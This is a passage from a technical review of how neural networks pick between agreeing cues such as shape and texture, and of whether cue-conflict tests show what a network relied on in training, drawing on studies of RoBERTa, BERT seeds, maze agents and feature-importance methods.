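Here *p* is the group's share of the data, *m* is the length of its average example, and *V* is the average variance within groups. If two groups have shares of 95% and 5%, and *m* and *V* are both 1, their weights are about 0.49 and 0.05. If examples hardly vary within groups, with *V* at 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. A rare group therefore has little influence mainly when examples within groups vary a lot, as real photographs do.

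The network also learns the larger group's direction faster, but the difference in weight remains after training ends. A network can therefore learn the few conflict examples in its training data and still follow the common cue on new ones. One proposed remedy is to penalize overly confident outputs during training. Lim and colleagues show that the common cue can dominate even with this penalty, so overconfident outputs cannot be the only cause. Their formula applies only to linear networks, but they found similar patterns in a small nonlinear network and in ResNet-18.

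### A few sentences that separate the cues

Putting coins in random places in some of an agent's training levels made it less likely to ignore them. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with language and also varied what the network had learned beforehand. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model now several generations old, on between 1 million and 1 billion words of ordinary text. They compared these with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

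Each model then learned to sort sentences into two classes. In one of the 20 tasks, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither. A model could learn the grammatical cue (the verb form) or the surface cue (the word "the"). The test sentences contained only one of the two cues and followed different templates from the training sentences. The score runs from 1, if the model always follows the grammatical cue, to −1, if it always follows the surface cue.

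Warstadt and colleagues first checked that each model could learn each cue by itself, and excluded results from those that couldn't. Even models with little pretraining passed most of these checks, but they generally followed the surface cue when their training data was fully ambiguous. Only the public version followed the grammatical cue with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface cue. They conclude that a model can represent a grammatical cue long before it tends to follow that cue over a surface one.

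They then replaced a few of the ambiguous sentences with ones in which only the grammatical cue gave the right label.

| Words of pretraining | Share of separating sentences at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partway through the switch at 0% |

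In one task, which set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalized words, a share of 0.1%, or 10 sentences in 10,000, was enough for the public version, while the versions trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1%. So the number of conflict examples a network needs also depends on its earlier training. The choice of cues mattered too. Most models preferred grammar to sentence length without any conflict examples, but strongly preferred capitalization to grammar.

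The amount of text is not the only possible explanation, because models with more pretraining could also be larger, and the public version had learned from more kinds of text, including news and web pages. Still, the experiment shows that pretraining can change which cue a model learns from the same ambiguous sentences. The calculation that starts both weights at zero does not include this effect.

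### Maze agents with two stages of training

Brown and Young varied earlier training even more directly by giving agents one goal and then another. Their agents moved through 8×8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 0.1 for every other step. The researchers first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of goal color (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different red or black goal, which added 96 agents for a total of 108 in the main analysis. Another 190 agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the full set to 298.

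Every agent then chose between objects in the same 276 pairs. One score per object for each agent predicted choices with 89.73% accuracy across all agents, excluding near-ties, in which an agent reached the two objects at rates less than ten percentage points apart. These scores allow comparisons between training histories. For example, averaging an agent's scores over all red objects gives the value of red to that agent.

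The agents trained in two stages still favored features of their first goal after the second stage. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage contained neither. Agents whose goals had included a wider variety of features also tended to pursue more kinds of objects.

The order of the two goals mattered when they shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order otherwise. Agents trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than agents trained only on the red cross did. The second stage mainly strengthened the value of red. Psychologists call this *blocking*, in which an animal that already expects a reward from one cue learns little about a second cue that appears alongside it.

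A small calculation shows how one learning rule can produce all of this. Suppose an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Training raises the goal's value to 1 and divides the increase equally between its color and shape.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
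| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, red already gives the red cross a value of 0.5, so only 0.5 is left to learn, and the cross shape gets half of that. The diamond keeps its value because no diamond appears in the second stage.

### A model that predicts preferences from training

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, follows nearly the same rule. It simulates how the values of features change over each stage of training, then converts those values into predicted choices. The main difference is that stronger features get a larger share of an increase, where a feature's strength corresponds to *a*² in the linear classifier.

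| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Training on a red cross should therefore give the cross about two thirds of the value and red one third. Training on a red diamond should give red slightly more than half. The real agents differed in the same direction. The one trained on a red cross was influenced more by crosses than by red, while the one trained on a red diamond was influenced more by red. In the model, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. The model uses the same 57 settings for every agent.

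The researchers compared the model with simpler versions to find out which parts of it matter. The table gives the average error of the predicted choices, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, where 0 is perfect.

| Model | All agents | Two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Both stages at once, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
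| No effects of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

A model that adds up feature values can achieve an error of 0.125 at best, and only if the values are fitted separately to each agent's observed choices. The full model comes close to this using only the training history and its shared settings. In 87.7% of the clear cases, it correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. The figure was 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

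The last column of the table is the best evidence for the model, because there the model predicted the effects of a second stage of training from agents that had only one. The version that uses only the last stage does poorly, which confirms that earlier goals matter. But ignoring the order hardly increases the error over all agents. In a test on held-out training histories, the difference between the full model and the version that ignores order was smaller than the margin of error. Brown and Young acknowledge that order explains little of the overall variation and that their model may not fully capture its effects.

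Researchers also infer the strengths from the agents' choices in conflict tests, so the model can predict the outcome of a new sequence of familiar goals but not the strength of a new shape. To predict that, they would need an independent measure, such as pixel count or how easily the feature can be decoded from an untrained network's activations.

All the agents had the same architecture and training algorithm. Brown and Young argue that the many combinations of goals partly make up for training each agent only once. However, the 96 two-stage agents are all copies of the first 12, so an unusual first run would affect nine agents. This is a real risk, given how much identically trained agents differed in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments.

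### Why shape won here and color won earlier

Shape usually outweighed color in these mazes, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Brown and Young don't compare the two results. Their fitted strengths suggest that the difference comes partly from the choice of objects, since red is stronger than the diamond but weaker than the cross. An experimenter who tested only red diamonds could have concluded that color wins here too. Black, the weakest color, is also the color of the maze walls, which probably made it a poor guide to the goal and lowered color's average strength.

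Image size is another likely reason. Each square of Brown and Young's mazes was 16 pixels wide in the agent's input, enough to distinguish a cross from a ring. In the earlier maze, an object could shrink to a few pixels, which can show its color but hardly its shape. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line in the cleaner 5×5 mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek. The color channels those agents used probably contributed to that choice.

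Training new agents on Brown and Young's objects at each of several sizes would test the explanation. If it is right, the fitted strengths of the shapes should fall faster than those of the colors as the objects shrink, and color should begin to win at some size. If shape still won when the objects were only a few pixels wide, the difference between the two mazes would have to come from the particular shapes and colors.

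## Whether conflict behavior shows what the network relied on in training

Brown and Young used an agent's training history to predict its choices when cues conflicted. Researchers more often reason in the other direction. They find that a network follows texture on conflict images and conclude that it relied on texture to classify ordinary photographs, where texture and shape agreed. Whether this conclusion is justified depends partly on what "relied on" means.

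### Three meanings of reliance

People use "reliance in training" for three different quantities, and the cue that ranks highest can depend on which one is measured. A cue's *contribution* is the part of the output on a training input that comes from that cue. Its *local sensitivity* is how much the output would have changed if the cue in that input had been slightly different. Its *reinforcement* is how much the training updates strengthened its effect on the output.

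In the linear classifier where a cat has a shape value of 1 and a texture value of 2, training stops when the output reaches 1. If both weights start at 0, shape ends up contributing 0.2 to that output and texture 0.8. If the shape weight instead starts at 0.8, perhaps because of earlier training on another task, the output for a cat is already 0.8, so the updates add only 0.2.

| Starting weight of shape | Added by training (shape, texture) | Final contribution (shape, texture) | Output for a cat with elephant skin |
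|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | −0.6, "elephant" |
| 0.8 | 0.04, 0.16 | 0.84, 0.16 | 0.68, "cat" |

Training reinforced texture four times as much as shape in both classifiers, but the second still depends mostly on shape and follows it in a conflict. The conflict test correctly shows that shape contributes more to the second classifier's output, but anyone who inferred from this that training had reinforced shape more would be wrong. Most language models and many image models start from pretrained weights, so this situation isn't unusual.

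Local sensitivity can differ from both. Suppose texture adds 4 points to the score at half its normal strength or more, and nothing below that. Shape adds 1 point at full strength and proportionally less when it is weaker. If both cues become 10% weaker, texture still adds 4 points and shape adds 0.9. The score is locally sensitive only to shape, although texture supplies four fifths of it and decides every conflict. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out this weakness in methods that measure importance by small changes. Such methods miss a threshold far from all the observed data.

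A cue can also contribute to the score without changing the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which trains language models to report what information they used, defines the influence of a piece of information by removing it, sampling four new answers and checking whether the answer changes. Information that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence, so the definition covers "dependence, not internal reliance." By this standard, neither cue influences the invented classifier that gives shape 1 point and texture 4.

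### What agreeing inputs leave open

With two cues that always agree, the training inputs determine only their combined effect. Let shape *s* and texture *t* each be +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. Any score that depends only on these two values has the form

score = *as* + *bt* + *cst* + *d*

The term *cst* represents the interaction between the cues, and *d* is a constant bias toward one category. In training, *s* and *t* are always equal, so their product is 1 and the score is *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* for a cat and −*a* − *b* + *c* + *d* for an elephant. These two scores determine only the sums *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. The score for a cat with elephant skin is *a* − *b* − *c* + *d*, which depends on *a* − *b* and *d* − *c*, two differences that the training inputs don't determine. For example, setting *a* and *b* to 1 and 4, 4 and 1, or 10 and −5 fits the training data equally well.

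D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate

growth rate = β − 1/*D*

where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a *D* of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2 days. In the standard model, however, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the first epidemic and about 4.5% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of *D* from which the fitting procedure started.

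A trained network, unlike its data, has particular values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If its score had this simple form, two agreeing inputs and two conflict inputs would be enough to calculate all four. The objection to conflict tests is that a real network is far more flexible, so its response to a cat with elephant skin may come from something that made no difference on ordinary cats.

### The extrapolation objection

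Hooker and Mentch make this objection to a popular measure of feature importance. The method shuffles a feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's predictions get worse. If two features always agree, shuffling one creates conflict inputs. In a medical dataset, for example, shuffling pregnancy status would make the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The model has no data about pregnant men, so it must extrapolate.

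In one of their simulations, two features had a correlation of 0.9, but the outcome depended only on the first. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, barely used the second feature where there were data. Away from the data, each tree predicted the average of some distant group of examples, and the second feature began to affect the predictions. Shuffling therefore made an irrelevant feature look important. Small neural networks trained on the same kind of data disagreed more with one another the farther the inputs were from that data.

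The problem also appeared in a simulation with ten features. Random forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three others with the same true effect, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. Linear models ranked the features correctly because a linear model applies the same weights everywhere. The objection is therefore strongest for flexible models, which can behave one way on their training data and another way elsewhere.

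Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept only part of this argument. They agree that if a particular trained network becomes less confident when someone replaces part of its input, the replacement undoubtedly caused the change. But they object when people expect such a test to show what the network learned from data, because the network's response to an unfamiliar input also depends on its random starting weights and on settings the designer chose for other reasons.

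They illustrate this with a network that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To test how much a word matters, the experimenter replaces it with a placeholder symbol that never occurred in training. Every test input is then the same symbol, and the network can't have learned from the training data how to label it.

An image of a cat with elephant skin is only partly unfamiliar, because the network learned something about both cat outlines and elephant skin in training, and only the combination is new. If the network combines the cues in roughly the same way when they disagree as when they agree, the conflict result reflects what it learned about each. This inference is weakest when the effect of one cue depends heavily on the other.

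Hase and colleagues made the test inputs familiar to the network by adding to each training batch a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its words removed, keeping the original label. This lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. But the remedy doesn't work for conflict inputs, because a cat with elephant skin would have to be labeled either "cat" or "elephant", and either label would teach the network the preference that the experimenter wants to measure.

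### A hundred runs of one language model

If chance affects how a network extrapolates, networks with the same training should agree on ordinary inputs and differ on conflict inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this with BERT, an early language model. They trained 100 copies to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

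One shortcut in this task is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear there. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where word overlap and syntax give different answers. McCoy and colleagues used pairs like these and pairs on which the shortcut works. Guessing would score 50% on each kind.

| Test sentences | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
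|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Word overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Of these, passive sentence misread as active | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the ordinary examples, so someone with only the ordinary test would have considered the runs interchangeable.

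D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The result shows how weakly ordinary training can constrain behavior on altered images, although pixelated photographs don't set two cues against each other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, which also differed only by seed, varied in much the same way.

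### Different cues or different extrapolation

If BERT runs differ on unfamiliar sentences, some may have relied on syntax in training and others on word overlap. But the runs may also have handled the training sentences in the same way and differed only on the unfamiliar ones.

In a genetics example from D'Amour and colleagues, the predictors certainly used different cues. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that they are nearly interchangeable for prediction. The researchers grouped such variants and built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of one variant per group. A variant left out of a predictor cannot affect it, so it is clear which variants each predictor relied on. The predictors did about equally well on British test subjects but varied much more on non-British ones, and their performance on the two groups correlated at only 0.135.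 Hooker and Mentch's small neural networks are closer to the opposite case. They agreed near the data and diverged mainly where there was none.

The evidence for the BERT runs is mixed. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues. The weights of runs that did relatively well on the overlap sentences were in separate *basins* from those of runs that failed on them. Basins are regions of low error with worse solutions in between. The two groups had therefore reached different solutions, so the difference in their behavior was probably not just noise on strange sentences. But two solutions with different weights could use the same cue on most training examples.

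The results on passive sentences are evidence that the better runs had not learned syntax in general. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", nearly every run predicted that "The senators helped the managers" follows, and the best run rejected such conclusions only 4% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues also found a cue-conflict pair in the ordinary test set. In the first sentence, a man leaves one horse in a village and borrows another from his uncle. The second sentence uses nearly the same words but swaps the horses. All 100 runs got the pair wrong, including those that did not follow word overlap on half of the artificial pairs. This suggests that even the better runs used overlap on ordinary text, though it is only one example.

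A fuller check would collect every pair in the ordinary test set where overlap is high and the second sentence doesn't follow. If the runs that do well on the artificial sentences also do better on these pairs, the runs probably relied on different cues in training. If all runs do equally badly on these pairs, they differ mostly in how they extrapolate to the artificial sentences. The best and worst runs differ by 1.2 points on 9,815 examples, or about 120 answers, so the total effect can't be large unless gains on some examples cancel losses on others.

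D'Amour and colleagues' study of gender stereotypes comes closer to such a check, because its test sentences are plain, such as "a doctor is walking". They trained 100 BERT predictors to rate how similar two sentences are, then measured whether each predictor placed a profession closer to "a woman" or "a man". The correlation between this measure and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across predictors, while performance on the ordinary task ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. Because the test sentences are so ordinary, extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain the spread in correlations, so at least some of the predictors probably did use gender differently.

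### When behavior in the conflict is the thing to predict

The extrapolation objection doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what a network will do when the cues separate. If a game-playing agent will encounter levels with the coin in other places, its user needs to know whether it goes to the coin. An agent that runs past coins in a test because of an accident of extrapolation will also run past them in use.

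This reply holds only if the test conflicts resemble those the network will encounter. Results on style-transferred images of cats may reveal something about a network's use of texture, but they are a poor guide to how a camera's network will behave in fog. The experimenter also has to test the network that people will use, because another run of the same training code may produce one that behaves quite differently, as happened with the 100 copies of BERT.

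The reply does not support claims about how the network gets ordinary inputs right. Geirhos and colleagues wanted to explain why networks do well on ImageNet, and behavior on conflict images is only indirect evidence about that.

### Conflicts too small to look strange

Research on human vision offers a way to stay closer to normal inputs. People judge depth from several cues, including how a texture shrinks with distance and how objects move relative to one another. Young, Landy and Maloney (1993), in *A perturbation analysis of depth perception from combinations of texture and motion*, tested a model in which the visual system combines such cues into a single estimate. A perturbation analysis changes one cue slightly and measures how far the perceived depth moves. If the combination is a weighted average, then

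perceived depth = *w* × depth from texture + (1 − *w*) × depth from motion

Suppose both cues indicate 10 centimeters and the experimenter changes the texture to indicate 11. If the observer now perceives 10.3 centimeters, texture has a weight of 0.3.

The size of the conflict matters because people may combine cues differently when the cues disagree strongly. Landy, Maloney and Young, in *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, planned experiments to test whether observers average cues that nearly agree but act as "robust estimators", giving less weight to an outlying value, as the cues diverge. If the texture indicated 30 centimeters and motion still indicated 10, an averaging observer with the same weights would perceive 16. A robust observer might discard the texture and perceive 10. A test with only this large conflict would then suggest that the observer ignores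 texture, although texture has 30% of the weight in ordinary scenes. The researchers' first results for texture and motion fit a linear combination.

Even a condition meant to present a single cue can contain an unintended conflict. *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues* discusses the possibility that a texture-only display also contains cues to the flat screen, such as the lack of blur. The observer would then average the depth indicated by the texture with a depth of zero. The paper compares this explanation with a model in which the cues combine as the square root of the sum of their squares and flatness has no effect. The weighted average is therefore a disputed model of human vision. A single-cue test of a network could have the same hidden conflict if the "neutral" background carries information.

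To apply the perturbation method to an image classifier, a researcher could blend a little elephant texture into a cat's fur, record the change in the log odds of "cat", and then repeat this with a small change to the cat's outline. In the linear classifier that starts from zero, weakening texture by 10% lowers the output by 0.08 and weakening shape by 10% lowers it by 0.02, which gives the correct ratio of four to one. But the method measures local sensitivity, so it would fail on the classifier with a threshold. It also can't test cues that don't vary by degree, such as the order of subject and object in a sentence.

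An image can also look almost normal to a person and still be far from normal for a network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses this problem for *counterfactual explainers*, programs that look for a minimal but meaningful change to an image that reverses its classification. If the changed image is out of distribution, the program has only produced an adversarial example. A realistic change, however, can reveal a cue the classifier uses. For a classifier of smiling faces, one edit turned the mouth into a smile, while another left the mouth alone and made a watermark more opaque. The second edit suggests that the classifier uses the watermark.

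*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses the same idea because, unlike a standard conflict test, it doesn't require the experimenter to guess the misleading cue beforehand. But if every smiling face in training had a watermark, an unsmiling face with one is still a conflict input, however realistic it looks. The edit also shows only that changing the watermark can reverse the network's answer, not how much the watermark contributed before the edit.

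Some newer methods still create unfamiliar combinations. *CID* (2025) measures a feature's importance by comparing distributions of counterfactual examples, and acknowledges that the program generating the examples treats the features as independent. If two cues always agree, such a program would pair values that never occur together, which is what Hooker and Mentch object to.

### Conflicts in ordinary data

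Cues in real data rarely agree perfectly, so a researcher can look for conflicts that already exist in the data. *UNMASK* (2026) does this as a first screening step for text classifiers. It finds training examples that contain a suspected cue but have a label the cue doesn't predict, and measures how often the classifier wrongly gives the label the cue predicts. It then compares this rate with the rate of the same error on examples without the cue.

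Suppose the word "refund" usually occurs in negative reviews. If a classifier calls 20% of the positive reviews with "refund" negative, but only 5% of the positive reviews without it, the word probably affects its answers. These are real reviews, so style transfer or strange wording can't explain the difference. But the positive reviews that mention refunds may also contain more complaints, and the classifier could be responding to those. *UNMASK* therefore follows this screening with a test on altered texts, which brings back some of the risk of extrapolation.

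Another drawback of using training examples is that the network may have memorized the exceptions. It would then label them correctly but still follow the cue on new examples, so held-out data give a better test. Natural conflicts are available only when the cues sometimes disagree. The original CoinRun training levels, for example, contain no misplaced coins.

### Tests during training

Testing a network at successive *checkpoints*, saved copies from different stages of training, gives some evidence about what training reinforced. *Shape or Texture* (2021) estimates how many dimensions of a ResNet-50's activations encode each cue during training. The activations were very sensitive to texture at first. The number of dimensions encoding texture then fell, and the number encoding shape rose. This happened faster with stylized images than with ordinary ones, and in some measurements of training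 on ordinary images, shape increased only marginally.

Texture's early dominance matters for reinforcement because errors are largest early in training. In the linear classifier initialized at zero, the first update alone supplies half of the final output. A cue the network finds first can therefore receive much of the reinforcement, even if another cue later becomes more prominent in the activations. However, these estimates describe only the activations.

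Conflict tests at checkpoints measure the network's output during training. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* compares the usual training on random crops of each photograph with training on the center of the photograph. Random crops often cut off an object's outline, which makes shape less reliable. Networks trained on center crops had a higher shape bias throughout training, so the cropping influenced the preference from early on. ResNet-50 finished with a shape bias of 28.4% when trained on center crops and 19.5% when trained on random crops. Because these tests all use conflict images, they show when the preference changed but not whether it applies to ordinary photographs.

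### Retraining without a cue

The extrapolation problem disappears if a new network learns the task without the cue. Hooker and Mentch recommend several tests that avoid the problem. The simplest removes a feature from the data, trains another model and measures how much worse it does. Another shuffles the feature before retraining, so that it is still present but useless. A third requires no retraining and gives the feature only values that are plausible given the other features. Their later revision of the paper, written with Zhou, includes "Variable Importance Requires at least One More Model" in its title.

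Their results for linear models show what these tests measure. For two features with correlation ρ, the importance of one is proportional to

weight² × (1 − ρ²)

With no correlation, the full importance remains. At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% remains. At a correlation of 1, both features have zero importance, because a new model trained without texture does just as well by using shape, and vice versa. Hooker and Mentch suggest also removing the two together, which measures their joint importance but not how much the original model relied on each.

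The difference can be large in real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled its values without retraining the model, but as quite unimportant when they trained a new model on the shuffled data. Other features, such as the season, probably carry much of the same information.

Retraining therefore shows whether the task requires a cue, but the original network may have depended on a cue that the task doesn't require. For example, the small network learned from patterns and ignored symbols. A new network trained without the patterns can learn the symbols instead, so retraining would make the patterns look unnecessary even though the original network needed them. Hase and colleagues make a related criticism of ROAR, a retraining test for methods that mark the important parts of an input. They note that ROAR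 evaluates large sets of these explanations at once and can't explain an individual decision by a particular network.

When cues agree perfectly in the training data, a researcher can't separate them by testing only the network's responses to inputs from the training distribution. If shape determines texture, the only plausible texture for a cat is a cat's, so swapping in a plausible texture changes nothing. The researcher has to use inputs unlike the training data, train another network, or look inside the existing one.

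### Why a losing cue may still be decodable

The most common way to look inside a network is to train a simple classifier, or decoder, to recover a cue from its activations. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained decoders to recover the shape or the texture of the standard conflict images from the last convolutional layers of networks trained with center crops of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

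| Network | Shape recovered | Texture recovered |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% |

AlexNet followed texture in most conflicts, with a shape bias of 37.5%, yet a decoder could recover shape from its activations better than texture. The decoder and the network's own output can use the same activations differently. If one unit responds to shape and another to texture, the output may depend only on the texture unit, while a decoder trained to recover shape uses only the shape unit.

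Training a network to produce the right label puts little pressure on it to discard information that doesn't affect the label. Much of that information may not come from training at all. Hermann and Lampinen used images of large letters made up of small ones, treating the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. They could decode either letter from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. An untrained network doesn't rely on either cue to do the task, so a decoder's success on a trained network is weak evidence that training made use of the cue.

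In the trained networks, shape became harder to recover in the layers closer to the output, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggest that these layers remove it. This is consistent with shape having little influence on the label, but the shape information that remains could still affect some answers. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and recording the output, as Mini and colleagues did when they swapped activations between mazes. Even if both sets of activations come from ordinary training inputs, combining one input's shape with another's texture may put the network in a state that never occurred during training, so the extrapolation objection applies to this test too.
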